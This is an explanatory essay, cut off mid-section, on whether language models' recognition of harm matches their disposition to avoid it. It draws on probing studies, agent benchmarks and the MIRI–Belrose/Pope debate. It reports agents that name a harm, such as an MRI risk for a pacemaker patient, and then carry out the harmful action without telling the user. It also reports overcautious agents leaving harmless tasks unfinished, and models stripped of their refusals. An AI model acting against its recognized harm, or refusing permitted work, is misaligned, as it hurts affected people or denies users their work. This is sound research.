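# Whether a language model's ability to recognize harm is the same as its disposition to avoid it

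## What do "recognizing harm" and "being disposed to avoid it" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most publicly available models to refuse harmful requests, and many of these models now work as agents that read email, fill in forms and confirm bookings. Such a model can often tell harmful requests and actions from harmless ones. Whether it avoids the harmful ones is measured separately, and the two results do not always agree.

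Suppose a colleague asks an AI agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. Mei's client record, on another screen, notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks on this pattern, where each page is harmless on its own and the harm comes from the combination. They showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reason in writing before answering chose to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and on only 9–15% of matched harmless ones. When those models worked as agents on the same pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of the ones they carried out. In one run an agent wrote that an MRI scan was "dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker" and then confirmed the scan. Proprietary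 models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five configurations kept harm this low partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone.

Whether recognizing harm and being disposed to avoid it are one ability or two depends a good deal on what each phrase means.

### From base model to aligned model

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Given a question about picking locks, a base model may continue with an answer, five more questions or a forum argument, since any of these could follow in the text it learned from. Alignment training then shapes its behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference optimization, they supply pairs of answers to the same prompt, label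 the better one, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers mix and repeat these stages to produce an aligned model. The stages usually act on the model's outputs, and none directly checks what the model represents about harm while producing them.

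### Reading and changing a hidden state

Researchers can look at those representations. At every layer, the model computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Each layer takes this list as input and updates it, and the model chooses its next token from the result. Editing the list therefore changes what the model does, which is the rationale *VIAS* (2026) gives for its method.

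A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. To find a direction for harmfulness in that space, researchers collect hidden states for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

v = m₁ − m₀

Here m₁ is the mean of the harmful set and m₀ the mean of the harmless set. Dividing v by its own length gives a direction u of length 1. A request with hidden state h then gets the score h · u, which measures how far along the direction it lies. An invented case with only two numbers per hidden state shows the arithmetic:

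| Request | Class | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a doctor's signature | harmful | (7, 3) | 7.4 |
| Track an ex-partner's phone in secret | harmful | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Coax a widow into signing over her savings | harmful | (2, 3) | 3.4 |
| Bake a loaf of rye bread | harmless | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Pick a name for a puppy | harmless | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Kill a frozen process on a laptop | harmless | (4, 1) | 3.8 |

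The harmful mean is (5, 4) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The two means score 6.4 and 1.4, and the midpoint between them, 3.9, is a natural cutoff. A new request with hidden state (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is above the cutoff, so it is classified as harmful.

A rule of this kind is called a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Many probes use a direction found by logistic regression instead of by subtracting means, but they score requests the same way. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. It requires no cutoff, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The requests in the table form nine harmful–harmless pairs, and the probe ranks eight correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89.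 In the remaining pair, the harmless request about a frozen process scores above the harmful one about a widow.

A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information a probe can use, although a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, such as by detecting alarming vocabulary. To test whether the direction affects the model's behavior, researchers edit the hidden state while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αu. With α = −3, the new request moves from (4, 2) to (1.6, 0.2) and its score drops from 4.4 to 1.4, the harmless average. Removal subtracts the part of the state along the direction, giving h − (h · u)u. This moves the request from (4, 2) to (0.48, −0.64) and reduces its score to exactly zero. If behavior changes after such an edit, the direction has some causal role.

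Any edit to a hidden state can disturb a model, so a good experiment also removes a random direction for comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions but left the behavior under study in place, while removing the fitted direction eliminated most of that behavior. Negative results also need careful interpretation, because several directions can carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case in which removing a probe's direction changed behavior but did not erase the information the probe had detected.

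### Four senses of recognition

"The model recognizes harm" can mean that a probe can decode the distinction between harmful and harmless from the model's hidden states. It can also mean that the model uses this distinction to compute its answer, that it reports the harm when asked, or that it mentions the harm unprompted in its written reasoning or reply. People easily move from one of these meanings to the next, but a model can satisfy one without satisfying the next.

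The step from decodable to used has the clearest counterexample. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Probes could read from its last layer whether a word began or ended a phrase, with 85% and 83% accuracy, where always guessing the commoner answer gets about 59%. The team then removed every direction in which they could find this information and had BERT predict words again. Its accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%, which is to say it did not suffer at all. Removing fine-grained parts of speech by the same method cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. BERT was relying on parts of speech at that point and ignoring phrase boundaries, and probe accuracy alone gave no hint of the difference. (It may have used phrase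 boundaries in earlier layers.)

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined language models' errors on medical questions. It found directions that a probe relied on, but adding them to the model's hidden states did not reliably change its answers. Harding proposed criteria in 2023, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), under which a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property for the task at hand.

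The case for separating a model's use of a distinction from its report of it rests more on argument than on measurement. A base model continuing a crime novel probably uses the difference between a threat and a greeting. If asked "Is this harmful?", it may continue with another question, because it was never trained to answer. An aligned model does answer, but it computes that answer from a new prompt, and the computation need not involve whatever shaped its earlier behavior.

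A model that reports a harm when asked will not necessarily volunteer it, either. In the *SEAM* tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with written reasoning made the harmful booking without telling the user about the problem in 50.3% of runs. In another 1.6%, it made the booking but mentioned the problem. A model that flags a harm when shown all the pages at once may also fail to flag it when asked mid-task. Zhou and colleagues paused runs at the final review page and asked the agents whether the action should go ahead. Agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the client record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

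A model that mentions a risk without being asked may still go on to produce the harmful content. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labeling harmful reasoning sentence by sentence, has separate labels for text that notes a risk and leaves it unresolved, text that notes a risk and overrides it in the same sentence (signaled by "but" or "however"), and text that gives a disclaimer followed by the harmful content.

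### What a disposition is

A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf, because fragility concerns what would happen if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects counterexamples to the simple definition that a thing is disposed to break if it would break when struck. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though the packing would stop it from breaking. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam were standing by to tear it apart. Philosophers call the first case masking and the second mimicking. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, whether or not those cases ever occur.

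On that account, a disposition to avoid harm is a stable tendency not to do or help with harmful things across many situations, including untested ones. One refusal is poor evidence of this disposition, since the model may be reacting only to a word such as "bomb", in which case it will probably also decline to help with bath bombs.

Even a long run of refusals can mislead if the requests are too alike. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on requests from seven areas of wrongdoing. Llama 3.3 gave substantive help with none of the 60 requests concerning environmental crime but with 51.7% of requests to design abusive surveillance, with the same weights and no special instructions. Testing it only on environmental crime would have suggested a general disposition to avoid harm that it lacks. The pattern is weaker in commercial products.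 Through GitHub's Copilot, GPT-4.1 helped with none of the corruption or election requests but with 35% of the surveillance requests, while Claude Opus 4.7 helped with 0.2% of requests across all seven areas.

Under the proportion account, it is hard to say which cases count and how much weight each should get, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For language models, the evaluator has to choose, which Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) openly accept in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define a trait as a score on a model's responses to a stated distribution of inputs, and call the trait consistent to the extent that repeated samples stay close to that score. The definition does not refer to internal states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that two systems can behave identically throughout a test but differ in what produces the behavior,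 and so behave differently afterward. The objection has force because the definition also covers untested situations, and knowing what produces a refusal is one of the few ways to predict behavior in them.

Some of what looks like a model's disposition comes from its instructions. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas (a utilitarian and a Taoist, for example) and had them judge one another's conduct. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the resulting trust scores, and the underlying model for 21%. The model therefore has some tendency that persists across prompts, but it is smaller than a test with a single fixed prompt might suggest.

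Dispositions also differ from abilities in that a disposition can be too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model this difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of an ability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty, a the steepness, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency, now represented by θ, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the tendency lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. They tested traits such as risk aversion, and their estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. They did not test harm avoidance, but it plausibly follows the same pattern. In *SEAM*, Claude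 Opus 5 almost never carried out a harm, but it also stopped before finishing 24–33% of the harmless tasks.

### Avoiding harm without refusing, and refusing without recognizing harm

A model can avoid harm by refusing, which means declining a request in words. An agent that notices the problem with Mei's booking can instead ask a question or book the 32 °C pool. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with written reasoning stopped and asked in 32.2% of the harmful *SEAM* tasks and chose a safe alternative in 6.5%. A model can also refuse a harmless request, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the direction for refusing inside a model differs from the direction for harmfulness.

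A model can also do no harm for reasons unrelated to caution. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1-sol carried out only 0.2% of the *SEAM* harms, but it ran out of steps in 93% of those runs and finished only 24.2% of the harmless tasks. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which tested models in several languages, therefore separates refusals from answers that are harmless only because the model produced nothing usable.

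Recognition and avoidance can thus combine in four ways. In the table, "recognized" means that the model identifies the harm, whether asked or unprompted.

| | Harm avoided | Harm not avoided |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm recognized** | An agent connects Mei's pregnancy with the 40 °C tub and asks before booking. | An agent writes that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirms the scan. |
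| **Harm not recognized** | A model misreads a harmful request in a language it handles poorly and returns something useless. | An agent never opens the email that mentions the pregnancy, and books the tub. |

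## Why would anyone expect knowing and caring to go together, or to come apart?

An agent looks broken if it calls a scan dangerous and then confirms the scan anyway. Some theorists of AI risk don't find this odd, and they said so years before any chatbot could discuss ethics. In their view, a machine can work out exactly what people value and still have no tendency to act on it. Their critics think modern training makes this unlikely, because a network that has learned what people value will readily use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

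### A genie that knows and does not care

In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, summed up the difference between knowing and caring with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He argued that a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than people do, may perfectly understand a request to fulfill someone's values and still act on some other criterion. He was answering the objection that such a request could not end in catastrophe, because the machine would be too intelligent to misunderstand it, powerful enough to carry it out, and not built to hate the person who made it.

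Bensinger objects to making "do what we mean" the criterion because programmers have to write the machine's first goals while it is still too simple to understand what they mean, and their own understanding of human values is incomplete. The machine then improves itself to pursue those goals. By the time it understands what its makers really wanted, it has only learned another fact about the world, and its goals give it no reason to adopt new ones.

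Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has made the same point that even if a system is clever enough to work out its makers' goals, someone must still build it to pursue them. His example is people, who know that evolution favored sex because it produces children, yet use contraception anyway. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, describes this as a failure of motivation to carry over to new circumstances. People who use contraception understand how to spread their genes but were never aiming to.

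The general principle is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

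*Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to a book by Soares and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an argument for the thesis. It describes a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person can work out how to make as many cubes as possible, and will keep going even though cubes are boring. The argument then supposes a machine with the same ability to calculate, wired to always take whichever action leads to the most cubes. The machine would need no false beliefs about morality and could get top marks in an ethics exam, but its answers would have no influence on what it does.

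The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals easy to build. *Orthogonality* likewise grants that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instill than others. The thesis refutes the argument that a sufficiently smart machine must be good, but it does not establish how likely a language model is to be indifferent to harm after learning from human writing and going through alignment training.

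Bensinger's point about the order of events also fits language models poorly. A base model learns a lot about human values from text before developers try to shape its behavior, so they can draw on that knowledge when they do. In 2023, people argued at length about how much this helps.

### Does a model that can judge outcomes solve part of the problem?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, started the argument after OpenAI released GPT-4. He began with two tasks that he attributed to MIRI. The first is to specify a value function, a rule that rates how good any outcome is by human standards. The second is to get a machine to maximize that function.

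He then argued that MIRI had expected the first task to be hard because human values have so many parts. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should survive the journey. Soares had used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because the order to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

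Barnett then distinguished a value function from mere understanding. A machine might understand human values but lie about them or say nothing, and then nobody could use its understanding. GPT-4 answered when asked, in words people could check, and he rated its moral judgment as close to an average person's. It also usually did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He argued that developers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function. If so, one of two supposedly hard tasks was turning out to be fairly easy, and MIRI should have become more optimistic about alignment as a whole.

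Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cares about human values. His argument leaves the second task untouched.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered at a later step, getting those values into the machine's preferences, because more detail leaves more room for error. He wrote that better prediction doesn't solve that problem, just as smoother ball bearings don't make a perpetual motion machine possible.

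Soares objected instead that the hard part of specifying values is finding a description of what is good that stays safe when a powerful system optimizes for it, rather than knowing whom to call when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets top marks from a model that judges plans. A person who shows the model ten plans will almost never see the mistake. But a planner that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about a hundred of these harmful ones, and their scores give it no reason to reject them. Soares added that most of the difficulty lies in Barnett's second task, since nobody knows how to make a powerful AI pursue a chosen goal.

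The two sides were partly answering different claims. Yudkowsky divides a machine's contents into predictions and preferences. He counts a model's answers to moral questions as predictions, which he had always expected machines to get right. Barnett meant something between the two, an external source of moral judgments that people can consult and build into another system. Yudkowsky thought Barnett was claiming that MIRI once expected machines not to understand people, but Barnett had explicitly said he was not claiming this. MIRI's defenders could not see why a source of moral judgments was progress if it did nothing to make a machine care.

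According to one commenter's restatement, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, "ask it what's good" is a very short instruction once GPT-4 is available, so very little information has to be built into the machine's goals. The reply was that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also short and would not make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the situation and cannot keep up with the machine, whereas a language model inside the system could have all of the machine's knowledge.

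Barnett has the stronger argument on one point. The grader in reinforcement learning can be a language model, so a rough version of his value function is already an ordinary training tool. But the grader supplies the judgment, and the model being trained may learn to get high scores without coming to care about what the grader is judging.

In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett makes the stronger claim that GPT-4's conduct is the best current evidence that alignment will be somewhat easy. He found the model more ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments it had almost certainly never seen. He concedes that it might only understand or predict morality.

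### Are values easy to connect to decisions?

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in a late 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They argued that human values cannot be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They added that language models can already make moral judgments about complicated actions. They therefore expected an AI to learn morality early, before it became dangerous, and then to want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

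Soares, who had only skimmed the essay, said this part made the usual mistake of confusing an AI that can figure out what people want with one that cares. Pope replied under the post that Soares had misread the claim, which was that human values are easy features to learn and to "hook up to decision making". The way training works makes this somewhat plausible. At each step, training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights to improve the score. If a model already represents harm in a form that later layers can use, training can produce refusals by strengthening a few connections, which should be quicker than building a new way to detect what to refuse.

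A commenter then objected that the essay's examples were of models evaluating actions and grasping a simple moral rule, neither of which is caring. The objection is fair. Success at moral evaluation shows that the feature exists, but it takes other evidence to show whether the feature affects the model's decisions. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* makes the same point about training, arguing that a model with quite different goals could score just as well if it understood that a high score served them.

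MIRI's defenders gave a general reason to expect models to acquire knowledge more easily than good values. A model with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad predictions, which training corrects, but a model with the wrong goals can still behave well during training, leaving no mistakes to correct. A critic answered that trainers decide what to reward, and if half of the examples reward decent conduct, then training penalizes indecent conduct as much as false beliefs. This is true of conduct, but one model may behave decently because it values people and another because decent behavior earns reward. If they behave identically, they get the same scores, and training will favor whichever motive is easier to reach from where the model started.

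Belrose and Pope's argument therefore works only if human values are easier for training to build on than the alternatives. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Marks agreed that AI systems should have no trouble imitating human value judgments. But suppose people reward a model by pressing a thumbs-up button, and during training they press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value either people's happiness or the pressing of the button. Both are simple ideas to a model that knows a lot about the world, and Marks saw no obvious reason for training to settle on happiness.

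Belrose also questioned the distinction itself. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's review, Belrose rejected Byrnes's claim that brains keep expectations and desires cleanly apart, arguing that beliefs and desires mix all the time and have no sharp boundary even in people. If that is right, it may be a mistake to look inside a neural network for a separate place where its preferences are stored. Even then, the genie argument requires only that a system can hold information that does not guide its choices, and BERT's unused knowledge of phrase boundaries is a small, well-documented example.

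Another commenter on Soares's post pointed out that GPT-4 not only shows that it understands a task but also does it. When a stranger helps someone in need, that person reasonably concludes that the stranger cares a little, without first ruling out a long-term plot. By the same standard, a model's helpful behavior is some evidence that it cares. It is weaker evidence than in the stranger's case, because developers trained the model to produce exactly that behavior and people know much less about what usually causes it in a model. Behavior in situations unlike those in training would be stronger evidence.

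### Judgment and motivation in people

Philosophers have long disputed whether knowing and caring go together in humans. David Hume held that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and not act on any of them.

Bostrom draws on Hume, but his argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, he argues, a strong enough desire could override them. A very intelligent system might also never form such beliefs, or might contain nothing that works like a belief or a desire. He even allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, since a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. Because of this last concession, whenever a language model passes an ethics exam and then behaves badly, someone can say that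 it did not fully comprehend the questions.

Moral philosophers disagree about how moral judgment is connected to motivation. Motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has, for that reason, at least some motivation not to do it. A stronger motivation can override this one, so the view allows for a thief who feels guilty and steals anyway. Externalism holds that the motivation comes from something separate, such as sympathy, fear of punishment or a wish to be good. On this view, judgment and motivation often occur together because most people have some of these.

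The test case is the amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. If such a person is possible, internalism in this simple form is false. David Brink, an externalist, argued in the 1980s that we can conceive of amoralists and should take their challenge seriously. R. M. Hare had already suggested how internalists could reply, which is that some apparent amoralists use "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean what others call wrong.

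In the 1990s Michael Smith defended a weaker internalism, on which someone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Someone who is depressed or exhausted can therefore sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. Smith's main argument starts from the observation that a good person's motivation changes when their moral judgment does. If a conscientious voter is persuaded that the other party deserves to win, their motivation changes too. An externalist can explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought it strange to make that desire central to a good person, who ought to care directly about honesty or the welfare of friends.

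Smith also compared the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who names colors as reliably as anyone because she wears a device that lets her feel them through her skin. Philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered color words, and her reliability can't settle the matter because both sides accept that she names colors correctly. A language model that sorted harmful requests from harmless ones without error would raise a similar question about whether it had mastered the word "harmful."

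Some real people partly resemble the amoralist. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can reason normally about moral questions but lack the usual motivation to act on their answers. Internalists can reply that judging a hypothetical case in a clinic differs from judging what to do oneself in the moment. They can make the same reply about a model that answers well on a questionnaire but badly during a task.

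### When would a model's verdict be sincere?

Internalism is only about sincere judgments, so applying it to a model requires a way to tell which outputs count as sincere judgments. A base model continuing a novel may write "that would be a sin" because a priest is speaking, but this is no more the model's judgment than it would be the novelist's. An aligned model that calls an act wrong because graders tend to approve of that answer is doing roughly what Hare described, which is reporting what others call wrong.

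A better candidate would be a verdict that stays the same when the wording, the assigned persona or the questioner's apparent wishes change. It should depend on what makes the act harmful, which in Mei's case is the pregnancy together with the water temperature. It should also show up in the model's other conclusions, such as its advice to someone else in the same position. These conditions are hard to meet, given how strongly an assigned persona shaped conduct in EigenBench.

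Evidence that a model's verdict is sincere has to come from something other than the action in question. If a sincere verdict had to affect what the model does, any model that acted against its verdict would count as insincere by definition, and no experiment could test internalism.

Motivation needs a stand-in too. A modest one is a causal influence against the harmful act, even if a stronger influence outweighs it. Steering can test for this by removing the direction that represents the model's judgment of harm and checking whether the model then does the act more readily.

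### What each view predicts

The orthogonality thesis alone predicts nothing about any particular model. Soares adds that caring does not come by default. If he is right, more capable models should recognize more kinds of harm, but they should get better at avoiding harm mainly where training rewarded doing so. Their good conduct should weaken as circumstances differ more from those in training, and further training should be able to reverse it without impairing their ability to recognize harm.

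If Belrose and Pope are right, a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests should need only a little alignment training to act on that distinction, and should also apply it to harms that the training didn't cover. They don't count jailbreaks as evidence against their view, because a person who jailbreaks a model is still controlling it. Marks replied that the developer wanted a model that would resist jailbreaks and failed to get one.

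Barnett's 2023 argument predicts that language models will be good judges, but not that they will act well. The natural way to test it is to check whether a model's judgments stay accurate when another system searches for plans the model will rate highly.

On simple internalism, a model that sincerely judges an act harmful should show some resistance even when it goes ahead. Smith's version allows the resistance to vanish, but only through a breakdown, so a gap between judgment and action should look like a lapse and tend to close when someone reminds the model of the fact it forgot. Externalists can accept a gap that persists even when the model is considering every relevant fact. They would also expect researchers to be able to remove whatever motivates a model without damaging its judgment. The office agents that Zhou and colleagues studied seem to show both kinds of gap. Their lapses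 over earlier emails look like the first kind, and the case of the confirmed MRI scan looks like the second.

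## Do models recognize harm before any safety training?

Belrose and Pope's optimism depends partly on whether a base model has already learned from ordinary text to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A base model may not answer when asked, so researchers usually look for this distinction with probes. Probes can show that the distinction is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Classifiers on the early layers

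In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024; not the *SEAM* team) compared base and aligned versions of several open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from three public test sets (AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench) and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless ones. They recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer, trained two simple classifiers on 70% of the prompts to tell harmful from harmless, and tested them on the rest.

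The classifiers did little better than guessing before the first layer. They were right about 80% of the time after it, and more than 95% of the time a few layers later. The results were about the same for base and aligned models, and the team concluded that models learn ethical concepts before alignment training.

The jump occurs at the first layer because that layer mixes information from the other tokens into the hidden state at the last token, which gives a classifier access to the prompt's vocabulary. Before that layer, the hidden state encodes only the last token, which is often a question mark or a full stop.

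Base and aligned models differed in the middle layers. A model's final step turns its last hidden state into a score for every next token, and researchers can apply the same step to an earlier hidden state to see which words it favors. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, layers 16 to 24 favored words like "sorry" for harmful requests and words like "glad" for harmless ones. The base version favored the same neutral words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. On this account, alignment training links a distinction the model already has to a negative response.

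To compare models, the team measured how consistently the middle layers favored the same tokens across harmful prompts. They listed the five highest-scoring tokens at a layer for each prompt, found the five that recurred most across prompts, and averaged the share of prompts in which each appeared. A score of 1 means every prompt had the same five top tokens. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model averaged 0.81 and complied with none of the plain harmful requests, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, another chat model, averaged 0.25 and complied with 11%.

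Across seven aligned models, this score correlated at −0.516 with compliance on plain harmful requests and at −0.810 with compliance on jailbreaks. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the first result could easily be chance. The second depends heavily on Meta's three Llama models, which had the three highest scores and by far the lowest jailbreak rates. Anything else Meta did differently in training could produce the same pattern. The score also counts any recurring words, negative or not.

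Zhou and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by replacing one middle-layer hidden state of a harmful request with an average taken from harmless requests. Compliance rose in all seven models, from 0.2% to 24% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 11% to 79% in the smaller Vicuna, but only from 0% to 1.7% in the smaller Llama 2. The middle layers therefore affect whether a model complies. But the swap replaces much more than a negative tone, so it can't show that the tone is responsible.

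### Base, aligned and refusal-removed models

More recently, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested four families of small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, an aligned model, and a copy of the aligned model that had lost its refusals because its weights were edited to remove the refusal direction.

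Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca to find a harmfulness direction for each of the 12 models. The test prompts included new ones from both sources, harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless half of XSTest, whose questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Mean AUROC was 0.982.

| Family | AUROC, base | AUROC, aligned | AUROC, refusal removed | Rotation, base to aligned | AUROC of base direction on aligned model |
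|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 18° | 0.973 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 17° | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 39° | 0.978 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 73° | 0.922 |

The first three columns of scores use a direction tuned to maximize AUROC, at the layer that worked best for each model. The last two columns use the simpler difference of means, at the base model's best layer.

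Probes average 0.981 on the base models and 0.984 on the aligned models, so alignment training adds almost nothing to what a probe can decode. Removing refusal also has little effect. Llorente-Saguer reports that the refusal-removed models score within 0.003 of the aligned ones, although the full results include gaps of up to 0.007, which is still small.

In three model families, the direction from the base model also worked on the aligned model, with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the aligned model's own direction. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees and the AUROC gap was 0.057, which understates the practical loss. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the base direction caught 17.5% of harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for the aligned model's own direction.

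### Could the probes be reading the wording?

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different authors, and they differ in more than harm. Every AdvBench prompt in Llorente-Saguer's data ended in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the punctuation before fitting anything, but other differences in style are harder to remove.

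The 2024 study has the same problem. GPT-4 and Claude wrote its harmless requests, while its harmful ones came from existing test sets. In an appendix, the team reports that its classifiers could tell GPT-4's harmless requests from Claude's with about 95% accuracy. Authorship alone can therefore produce the kind of accuracy that the team had taken as evidence of ethical concepts. GPT-4's requests were shorter, at about 10 tokens against 14, but the team could not say whether length was the reason. The classifiers also told jailbreaks from plain harmful requests with at least 97% accuracy by the sixth layer. The team took this to mean that jailbreaks leave early recognition intact, but jailbreak prompts tend to look odd, and the classifiers may just be detecting the oddness.

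In 2026, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3, from its random starting weights to the finished aligned model. At each checkpoint, they computed directions for seven types of harm, using up to 1,000 harmful prompts per type from a collection called BeaverTails and the same number of Alpaca prompts. AUROC was already very high at the random starting weights, before the model had learned anything. Even an untrained network gives each token its own list of numbers, so if "steal" appears mostly in the harmful prompts, the average for those prompts will differ from the average for the Alpaca prompts, and the direction will reflect that difference. A model can therefore have a high AUROC on data like this without knowing anything about harm.

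Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. For some types of harm, this lowered AUROC early in training from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, AUROC stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so some cue unrelated to meaning had survived the rewriting.

Probes that rely on such cues should fail when the cues change, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that many do. Their probes on seven aligned models were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets the probes were trained on. But a probe trained on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B detected only 41.7% of harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. One probe for Gemma 3 27B detected none of the HarmBench prompts. On familiar datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short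 phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, so the probes gained little from using the models' hidden states.

The team also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." Probes labeled 63–92% of these harmless requests harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same requests, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate certain instruction phrasings with harm. Probes on three base models did about as badly on new data as probes on their aligned versions, so alignment training didn't help much.

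This is strong evidence against those probes, but weaker evidence about the models. The training data contrasted harmful requests with ordinary ones phrased differently, so a probe could learn to separate them by phrasing. The same hidden states may have contained a signal that tracked harm better. Wang and colleagues suspected this because aligned models classified requests correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly. However, they tested only aligned models, and they used ordinary datasets, on which classifiers based on word counts can also do well.

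### What remains when researchers control the wording

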